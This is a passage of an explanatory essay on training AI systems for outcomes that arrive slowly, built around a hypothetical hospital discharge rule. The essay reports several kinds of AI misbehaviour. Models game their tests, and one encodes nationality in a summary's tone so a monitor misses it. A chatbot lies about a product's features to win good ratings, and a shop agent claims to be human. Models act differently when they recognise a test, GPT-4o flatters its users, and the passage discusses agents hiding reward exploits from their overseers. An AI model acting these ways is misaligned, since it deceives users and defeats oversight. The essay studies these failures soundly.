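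Other tests of such "digital twins" have been less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on both the people and their twins. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, against 0.746 for a model given only demographics and 0.629 for random answers. Across people, the correlation between a twin's answer and the person's averaged 0.20. The twins' average answers were about as close to the truth as the average of ten real people's answers would be.

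A simulator for training needs to get the effects of actions right, but it can get them wrong even when its answers are realistic. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used LLMs to simulate 59,508 participants in a climate-psychology experiment that had tested 11 interventions in 62 countries. The LLMs' answers were almost as close to people's real answers as the predictions of regression models fitted to human data. But the LLMs' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 percentage points, twice the regressions' error.

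Li and Ji also chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers in the control group, as a developer without a trial would have to do. This made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. In the most extreme case, the error for actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. One reason is that the simulated people were too consistent. The correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was only 0.11 among real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 among those simulated by one model, depending on the prompt. All three models were small and are now old, so the size of the errors may differ in current ones. Even weak models are enough to show that a simulator can give realistic answers and still get the effects wrong.

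In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found the same split in 12 classic behavioural experiments. In four of them, the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*. Vivalt gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect without simulating participants. All the results came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect of the other papers. The models' stated ranges contained the true result about as often as they should have, and were wider for effects that were harder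 to predict.

This weakens the argument when the intervention is of a familiar kind and many real trials inform the forecast. But the errors varied a lot, a few papers accounted for much of the total, and the forecasts were about average effects of interventions that somebody was able to test. For the hospital, an error of 0.053 standard deviations would be about 0.9 percentage points in the death rate, three times the improvement it is looking for. The typical error might be smaller for such a small effect, but only because a forecast of zero would also be nearly right.

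Shao and colleagues show how often such near-zero forecasts can count as accurate. In an earlier study, GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the real effects. Shao and colleagues could confirm that 58 of 156 predictions were within 0.2 standard deviations of the truth. But for 42 of the 58, a forecast of no effect would have passed the same test. The other 16 are evidence of skill, since a model that ignored the interventions would have been expected to get only 1.6 of them.

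### Repairing the simulator

Developers can build several simulators and distrust any result on which the simulators disagree. This catches mistakes that come from a lack of data, because each simulator will fill the gap differently, but it misses any mistake that all the simulators share. For example, ten simulators fitted to the doctors' archive would all make day three look safer.

Another approach is to vary the simulator's settings during training, so that the policy has to work under all of them. Robot developers vary friction and sensor noise, and the added randomness in the fireball game had a similar effect. This works if reality lies within the range of settings. The hospital could vary the infection rates in its simulator, but if the simulator leaves out a cause of death, no setting will include it. Too much variation also hurts performance, as when the score in the fireball game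 dropped from 1,092 to 753.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) trains a simulator using two players. One searches for the policy on which the simulator's prediction is furthest from the real result, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that error. The method is meant to correct the errors that policy training would otherwise exploit. But it needs information about how those policies perform in reality, and the hospital can't gather it by trying policies on patients when its simulator is likely to be badly wrong about them.

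The most dependable way to correct a simulator is to add a small amount of real experience, which also improved the web agents trained in DreamGym. Wang and colleagues measured how much this helps with simulated people. They used models to estimate how much Democrats and Republicans exaggerate each other's hostility, then corrected the estimates with real people's answers. The actual exaggeration is 24 to 38 points.

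| Average error in points | Uncorrected | With 25 real people | With 500 real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26.5 | 14.5 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.9 | 31.8 | 29.5 |

Two of the three models improved greatly, but most of the improvement came from the real people's answers. Adding simulated answers seldom made the estimate more precise than using the real answers alone. Even under ideal conditions, it reduced the estimate's variance by at most 6.9%. A real trial corrects the simulator only for what the trial tested, so a policy that training has moved far from current practice needs a new trial.

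### A simulated shop and a real one

Running a small shop is one of the few kinds of task that have both simulated and real consequences. *Vending-Bench* (2025), from the AI safety company Andon Labs, puts an AI agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent can send emails, research products and check its stock and money. A second agent stands in for the people who would restock the machine, collect the cash and set the prices. Each action moves the simulated clock forward.

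Andon Labs also helped the AI company Anthropic run a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Anthropic reports that employees talked the model into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and that at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

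The simulated results looked much better. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs Project Vend Testing Autonomous AI Agents*, a secondary account, reports that leading models earned thousands of dollars on average in Vending-Bench, compared with $844 for a human, although some runs ended in a "meltdown". The comparison with the real shop is loose because the account names different models from the one that ran it, and one month in one office is a small sample. The reason for the real losses is more informative than their size. If simulated customers only decide whether to buy at the posted price, they never press for a discount, so an agent that would give in to pressure scores as well as one that wouldn't.

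For a second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and made other changes, including adding an AI "CEO" to supervise the shopkeeper. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the shop became profitable, though the CEO's contribution was mixed. Developers learned about customers who keep bargaining from the real shop, and could now add them to a simulator.

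AI agents look less capable in a newer simulator, *AutoVend* (2026), where an agent runs a network of vending machines and each restock requires a paid visit to the site. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple rule-based program. So whether AI agents seem able to run a vending business depends partly on which costs and difficulties the designers include.

### When the model can tell a test from real use

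Even an accurate simulator can mislead if the model behaves differently inside it. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for signs that a model treats its situation as a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published experiments on models that take covert actions, such as withholding information from their users. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises, editing a model's written reasoning to add or remove passages about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. Training the models against covert actions made such actions less frequent but also increased evaluation awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the model treating the situation as a test.

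The same paper cites an analysis in which a model's internal activity showed signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, in 16% of a test of destructive coding, and in under 1% of real conversations. It also cites an alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7 in which the model mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own tests, but notes that counting them gives only a lower bound on recognition, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

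It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed signs of this recognition inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some tests. But a 2026 study of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, found that adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on their answers. The effect seems to depend on the model and the test, so a developer can't assume there is none or use a standard figure to correct for it.

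The hospital's discharge rule is a short program that gives the same answer for the same record in a test and in use. An AI agent that decided each case itself might not, particularly if it could distinguish invented patients from real ones. The hospital could make this less likely by testing the agent on real past records. To find out whether any difference remains, it would have to compare the agent's decisions in the simulator with its decisions about patients actually waiting to go home.

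## Can expert judgement or feedback from live use replace the outcome?

A senior doctor at the hospital could read each decision to send a patient home and score it the same afternoon, based on how such patients usually do. The scores would then be available for training within hours instead of 30 days. The hospital could also deploy the system and train it on quick feedback, such as complaints and patients' ratings. Developers of language models already use both substitutes.

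### Turning expert opinion into a checklist

Doctors can't read millions of attempts, so developers write a checklist of what a good answer should contain, called a rubric, and have a language model check each attempt against it. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 20,000 medical questions, each with a rubric of seven or eight items on average. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give, in the first four hours, to a man whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The usual formula gives 780 units, but correcting the acidity all at once is risky, so the reference answer is about 150.

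The rubric for this question has seven items, including the formula, the dose of 150 and the reason for caution. If w is the weight of an item, and c is 1 when the answer satisfies it and 0 when it doesn't, then

reward = sum of (w × c) / sum of w

Each essential item has a weight of 1.0, each important item 0.7, each optional item 0.3 and each warning about a pitfall 0.9. The weights of all the items add up to 5.3. An answer could use the right formula and read the patient's figures correctly, but recommend all 780 units. It would satisfy items worth 2.0 out of 5.3 and score 0.38, even though its dose is five times too high. Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10.

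One study tested several ways of scoring on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. It used some of the conversations for training and kept 1,000 for testing.

| How the judge scored answers during training | Test score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
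| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |

HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so some of the gain may come from training on the same kind of grading. On science questions with known answers, a model trained with rubrics scored 7% higher in relative terms than one trained on overall marks, compared with up to 31% higher on HealthBench. Training with rubrics therefore also helped on questions with known answers, though much less than the HealthBench scores suggest.

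A rubric sets out how to grade answers to questions that have no single right answer, and it reflects what its writers already believe. If a dose other than 150 were better for the patient, an answer that recommended it would lose marks. Rubric writers also have trouble listing dangers in advance. Removing the warnings about pitfalls from the rubrics left the test score unchanged at 37.2%, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing useful warnings requires anticipating how the model will fail. A rubric for the discharge rule would mention missing temperature readings only if somebody had already thought of them.

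Researchers are now extending rubrics to other kinds of task. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) use them to train agents. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project that got better results by using programs to check closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions than by using either alone.

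### Approving each step in advance

An agent that works in several steps can use an early step to influence how a later one is scored. Suppose the hospital's agent first designs the procedure for tracing discharged patients and then writes the discharge rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with all the reward that follows it, so the agent would be rewarded for a tracing procedure that misses deaths outside the city, because missing them lowers the recorded death rate.

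Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, training maximises only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent gets no credit for what happens later, so training gives it no reason to arrange a favourable score in advance. It can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

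In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on thorough, held-back tests. Training with MONA produced better code, though the measured score was lower.

In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the summary's tone, so the same finances sounded worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A model that monitored the summaries for mentions of nationality didn't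 detect this. The model trained with MONA made decisions that didn't depend on nationality.

Approval in MONA has to be based on the overseer's expectations rather than on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decision that a fixed model made after reading the summary, the hidden signals came back. MONA therefore deliberately keeps outcomes out of the approval, so there is also no need to wait for them.

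An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see why it is good. In a 2016 game of Go, the program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would probably not have found it. They don't recommend the method for today's systems, and their experiments involved only two steps or a very simple grid world. MONA also can't prevent single-step tricks, such as a persuasive but wrong explanation that wins the overseer's approval.

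### Judging after a simulated outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses chatbots that get good ratings by misleading users. For example, a shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution asks a chatbot for advice. The chatbot falsely says that a certain model has it, and the shopper gives the conversation a good rating. The rating depends on the shopper's expectations, which the chatbot can influence. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the purchase and its result, and show them to the person or model giving the rating before asking for it.

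In their simulations, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. The value was 1 for the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable product. The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
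|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Anyone who looked only at the first row would have thought the two chatbots equally good. But this outcome was unusually easy to simulate, because the features of every product were on file. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator would help, since nothing the chatbot tells the shopper can change the simulator's mistakes. This protects against persuasion, but the mistakes can still mislead the judges. If the hospital's simulator wrongly showed patients doing well after going home on day three, the judges would reward sending them home then.

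Farquhar and colleagues object to letting judges see outcomes at all, because an agent can learn to manipulate what they see. The disagreement is partly about whether an agent is more likely to mislead people or to manipulate outcomes. A shopping chatbot can easily mislead a customer but can't change whether a television has 8K resolution. An agent that manages a hospital's records has more control over the outcomes that judges will see, so the objection is much stronger in that case.

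### What the judges have had a chance to learn

All these methods rely on somebody's judgement of what leads to good results. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out when such judgement deserves trust. Kahneman had studied experts' errors, and Klein had studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions quickly. Despite their opposite views of experts, they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters largely meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't, even when they feel confident.

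The same person can be an expert in one part of a job and not in another. A hospital doctor finds out within minutes whether a patient can climb stairs, but often never learns how that patient is doing three weeks later. The doctor's judgement of the patient's strength today is therefore more trustworthy than their judgement of the 30-day risk.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from quick feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he infected them because he didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true, and he never saw what would have happened if he had left the patients alone.

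The obstacles that keep outcomes out of a training loop have therefore also limited what human judges could learn. A language model acting as judge is limited too, because it learned about medicine mostly from what people wrote. But a doctor who has never followed up a patient can still have read trials that followed thousands, and a good rubric includes their results. Judgement can thus be a good substitute for outcomes that somebody has already measured in similar cases. It is much weaker for a new kind of action, such as a discharge rule that no hospital has tried.

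### Fewer errors in Nairobi, but no clear effect on patients

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares expert judgement with patients' outcomes in ordinary medical practice. It studies AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reads the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The study covers 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it.

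A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know about the tool, read the records of a random sample of visits. After a month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Among those who answered, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

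The study's figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. If we ignore differences between clinicians, the sample-size formula for comparing two death rates gives about 750 visits in each group to detect that drop. Detecting a drop from 4.3% to 3.8% takes about 24,000 patients in each group, more than three times as many as answered the phone. The doctors could therefore see an improvement in treatment decisions, but it was far too small to detect in the patients' outcomes.

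Their ratings were noisy, though. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance. Such disagreements largely cancel out over thousands of visits, but the tool may also have biased the ratings in its favour. Clinicians who had it wrote longer notes, and the doctors on the panel saw only the notes. Some of the improvement could therefore be better record-keeping instead of better care.

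Korom and colleagues also had two language models rate the visits. The models agreed with the doctors more often than the doctors agreed with each other, but their ratings showed treatment errors falling by 21.5% and 19.1%, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because AI Consult is itself a language model that judges notes, so it helps clinicians write notes that language models rate highly. If a developer used such ratings as a reward, training would strengthen this effect. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

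Reviewers can also learn from a single death, which is too little data for a statistical comparison. For clinicians without access, the tool ran in the background and stored its warnings without showing them. One of these clinicians' patients, a young adult with chest pain, died. The stored warnings had recommended examining the heart and lungs more closely, and reviewers judged that following them might have prevented the death, though they couldn't show that the patient would have lived.

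In June 2026 researchers published a second, smaller trial, whose main measure was how patients fared. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) calls it one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves results for patients. The trial involved 9,691 of Penda's patients and, according to ReachMD, 103 clinicians. Reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had the tool again judged that those with it made better diagnoses and treatment plans. But the medical news site epocrates reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't, not a significant difference.

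If the groups were about equal in size, the true effect could be anything from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more, and the range is wider still because patients of the same clinician aren't independent. The tool may still help patients, but the trial shows that two rounds of favourable expert ratings were not enough to establish a benefit. Some benefits may also take more than 14 days to appear. A clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home.

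### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think AI developers rely on human judgement too much. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems trained on human data are approaching the limits of what such data can teach. Scores from human raters have a similar limit. A rater who scores an action before its consequences are known will mark down any strategy that is better than the rater realises, so the system can't learn it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation for the sake of safety.

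Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the world instead. People already measure many useful quantities, including heart rate, exam results, profits, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. An agent would act over months or years in one continuous stream of experience, so it could learn from results that come long after a conversation ends. For example, a health agent could track its user's sleep and exercise through a watch and adjust its advice. The user would state a goal, such as getting fitter. A second learning system would work out which measurements to reward, and would change the reward if the user was unhappy with the result.

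Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated about a hundred million more through its own practice. But a program checked those proofs, so AlphaProof is better evidence for learning from automatic checks than for learning from the world. Silver and Sutton acknowledge part of this difference. A new drug, they note, will still need trials that can't be finished overnight, and they regard such delays as a natural brake on how fast AI can improve.

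Their proposal avoids a judge's blind spots. It also addresses some of the obstacles, because an agent with millions of users could vary its advice at random and compare the results. But a watch can't show whether one user's heart rate fell because of the agent's advice or because spring had arrived. And to learn about rare disasters from experience, an agent would have to cause some of them.

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe goals, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents could become extremely capable, but he objects to the proposed reward. An agent rewarded for its user's fitness could score best by forcing the user to exercise. He thinks letting the user's feedback choose among a hundred measurements doesn't help if a powerful agent would do harm by maximising any combination of them.

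Today, developers who see an agent exploit a reward correct the problem, and Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while. It stops working once an agent can foresee the correction and hide its behaviour. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger but give up much of the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive. Byrnes therefore considers MONA too limiting as well, and says that nobody, including him, has a reward that solves the problem.

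Companies have a strong incentive to fix the cheating they can see. One counterargument is that they will therefore have to solve the problem on the way to more capable agents, since they can't sell agents that cheat. But Byrnes is concerned about cheating that leaves the measured results looking good, which neither customers nor developers would notice. He predicts a sudden failure in agents that don't exist yet, so no experiment has tested his prediction. His more basic point, that a measured quantity can improve while what people care about gets worse, already has plenty of support, including the heart drugs that suppressed extra beats and killed patients.

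### Where quick feedback works

Live feedback works well when a product makes many small suggestions and users react at once. In September 2025 the company Cursor described how it trains the model in its code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. In the company's example, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

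0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to make suggestions only when it has at least a 25% chance of success. Collecting the data for one update took up to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

The four obstacles hardly matter when programmers accept or reject an AI's code suggestions. Programmers react within seconds, mostly to the suggestion itself. Random differences between them average out over millions of cases, and undoing a bad edit takes one keystroke. But acceptance only shows that a programmer liked the look of the code. It doesn't show whether the code will fail months later, or even whether it saved time. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster, although it had slowed them down.

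### When users prefer the wrong thing

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour more agreeable answers. It believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Because the update combined several changes, it isn't certain how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

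Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the tests and the trial, and later called this the wrong decision. The experts' judgement was better than the live feedback here, probably because flattery is visible in the answer itself. This also let the public notice the problem within days. People would not have reacted so quickly to bad advice whose effects took a year to appear.

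Patients' reactions were misleading in a similar way in Nairobi. Korom and colleagues looked at how often patients went to another pharmacy or clinic after their visit. Among patients given drugs that the doctors on the panel judged inappropriate, 7.9% went elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate drugs. Patients who got drugs they didn't need seem to have felt well looked after. An AI system rewarded for keeping patients from going elsewhere could learn to prescribe such drugs more often.

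The hospital would have the same problem if it trained its discharge rule on patients' ratings. Many patients are glad to go home a day early and would rate the hospital highly as they left. If the hospital waited 30 days to ask, its ratings would leave out the patients who had died.

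## Could a model learn to foresee consequences without being rewarded for them?

Simulators, rubrics and ratings are attempts to give the hospital's system a score that reflects what happens to patients. People often learn to foresee consequences without such a score. An engineer can design a dam to last a century, though she won't live to see whether it does. She learned to reason on problems with quick answers, such as exercises and laboratory tests, and applies that reasoning to the dam. If a language model could do the same, developers could train it on mathematics and code, where answers can be checked quickly, and it would also gain good judgement about slow consequences.

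### The argument for transfer

In an exchange with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training on human preferences, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed that trial and error is very difficult on real tasks with long feedback loops. He expected developers to teach models good reasoning on tasks with short loops instead, and then use those models on tasks with long ones. People do something similar when they quickly learn sophisticated concepts in an unfamiliar field from spoken instructions and feedback.

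Steven Byrnes, who objected to the rewards Silver and Sutton proposed, makes a similar argument against the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In an essay on automating AI safety research, Carlsmith wrote that training on very long outcomes is hard because each one takes so long and there are so few of them. Byrnes replies that people flew to the moon without having trained on moon flights, using the same brains people have had for millennia. He imagines giving an AI system $100,000 and promising it a reward if it turns the money into a billion dollars, with the reward given only after a year of checks for lawbreaking. He says Carlsmith's argument would also prove that no person could decide to make a billion dollars and succeed. Byrnes doesn't recommend this plan, which he expects to be very profitable until it ends in catastrophe.

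The hospital's discharge rule shows how transfer might work. A model that had learned to look for unhandled cases in software could detect that the program treats a missing temperature reading as normal, before any patient died as a result. Its training data would also include accounts of epidemics, failed projects and clinical trials, so it would have learned a good deal about consequences that nobody had rewarded it for predicting.

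Reasoning helps less with the version of the rule that sends home patients who get worse slowly. Whether deaths rise or fall depends on how many infections early discharge prevents and how many it makes more dangerous, and a model doesn't learn those rates by practicing mathematics.

### From short horizons to long ones

Christiano thought that prediction skills might well extend to longer time horizons. If a model makes good predictions over 1, 10 and 100 minutes, he considered it an open empirical question whether it would also do well over 1,000. A model that could predict well over horizons from one second to one month would cover six orders of magnitude, and going from a month to two years adds only about one more.

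Ngo answered that a longer task is often a different task. For example, increasing someone's knowledge over ten minutes means telling them things, but over a year it might mean doing new research. He therefore expected transfer to come from a general tendency to follow instructions, not from extending each task separately to longer periods. He thought prediction might be an exception because it is a very natural concept.

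Christiano also mentioned a way to train on long outcomes with short waits, which is to have the model predict its own later judgement. Suppose the model estimates each morning the chance that a patient will die within 30 days of going home. If its estimates are right, then for patients in the same condition

estimate today = average of the estimates tomorrow

A trainer can therefore move each estimate towards the next morning's and wait one day instead of 30, a method called temporal-difference learning. But a model that answers 50% every morning also matches each estimate to the next. The estimates carry information about deaths only if the trainer compares the last one with what happened, so somebody still has to record who was alive on day 30.

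Christiano worried mainly about what would happen if the transfer succeeded. A model might learn to plan over long horizons while still pursuing the goal it was scored on. If training had rewarded the hospital's system for freeing beds, better foresight could help it keep beds free for years, for instance by steering frail patients to other hospitals before they were admitted. The system would foresee the consequences for those patients but give them no weight. Ngo thought a model was more likely to learn to do what people ask, and Christiano considered both outcomes possible.

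### What the human example supports

The moon landing shows that people can succeed at a long project without having been trained on a similar one. But the engineers tested their engines on the ground and flew a series of missions before the landing. Much of the project consisted of steps that gave quick feedback, and the physics stayed the same throughout. A government reforming its pensions can't test the reform in this way. The long-range political forecasters whom Kahneman and Klein distrusted could reason as well as other people, but their environment was still unpredictable.

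Byrnes's example of making a billion dollars is weaker evidence. Many people set out to get rich and very few make a billion, so the successes don't show how much was due to foresight rather than luck. An economy in which thousands try and a few succeed is also a slow form of trial and error.

Human brains have also been shaped by more than short tasks. Evolution selected them over thousands of generations by how many descendants survived, an outcome that takes decades to become clear. People then added written records of how other people's plans turned out. A language model gets those records from its training text, but it has not undergone that selection.

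### Tasks that take a person sixteen hours

The best-known evidence that models can handle longer work comes from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. They then fitted a curve for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes.

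In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new METR evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's second-hand account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

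This length is the time a person needs to complete the task, not a delay before feedback. An AI agent usually finishes a 16-hour task in much less than 16 hours. In the original set of 170 tasks, a program running in the task environment scored every task, so nothing that happened after a task ended could affect its score. Kwa and colleagues list other ways the tasks differ from real work: the environment seldom changes unless the agent acts on it, very few tasks penalize a single mistake, and none involve other agents.

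One task does require a kind of foresight. The agent must choose a language model's size and training length and predict the resulting error, using only trial runs with less than a fiftieth of the full run's computation. A program then scores the choice and the prediction. It can do this because the larger model is still small enough to train, so the consequence is easy to check.

Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. These include irreversible mistakes, changing environments and "difficult counterfactuals", where the agent can't easily tell whether its own action caused an effect. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have at least 9. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But models improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones. On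 tasks of under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

This is some of the better evidence for transfer, since it suggests that models do worse on messy work but still improve at it. However, it covers only work tidy enough for a program to score.

It is also unclear how much of the growth in time horizons comes from transfer. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the main researchers on the original study points out that any task a program can grade can become a training environment. Developers may therefore have trained their models on tasks much like METR's, in which case the growth mainly confirms that verifiable rewards work on verifiable tasks. The note also reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that depends on vision than for software. Epoch AI also considers it very unclear how far the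 estimates generalise. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program, performance dropped substantially.

Time horizons also can't measure rare failures well. According to the note, measuring the length of task at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, the same number the rule of three gives.

### From mathematics to conversation

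A controlled experiment can separate transfer from direct training. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, with a program checking its answers. They trained another on general questions, mostly about science and technology, with a second model comparing its answers with the correct ones. They trained a third on open-ended chat requests, with a model of human preferences supplying the reward.

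The last two columns show how often a larger language model preferred the copy's answers to open-ended requests over those of a fixed competitor.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| General questions, checked answers | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
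| Chat requests, preference model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics improved coding by 24 points, although the problems contained almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but much less than direct training did. A model trained on 46 times as many checked questions still did worse on conversation than a directly trained one, scoring only 30.3% and 65.0%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, training on mathematics left the score at 43.4%, and training on general questions lowered it to 38.9%.

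The third copy gained about as much in mathematics as the first, even though none of its answers were checked. Yin and colleagues suggest that the preference model may reward sound reasoning. Alternatively, any reasonable training could draw out abilities the base model already has. If so, some of the apparent transfer from mathematics to conversation comes from those existing abilities, and would be a poor guide to how well new skills transfer.

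Conversation also doesn't test foresight, because the judge scored each answer as it stood and nothing that happened later could prove it wrong. Forecasting is a closer test. The model in *Future-as-Label* could already solve mathematics problems, but its forecasts were hardly better than answering 50% every time until its trainers rewarded it for outcomes. In both conversation and forecasting, general reasoning left a large gap that direct training reduced.

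### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's November evaluations included some tasks that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test requires some foresight, because the designer must anticipate how AI systems will respond to it. But these results don't show how close the designs came to being useful, and one round of results can't show how fast models are improving.

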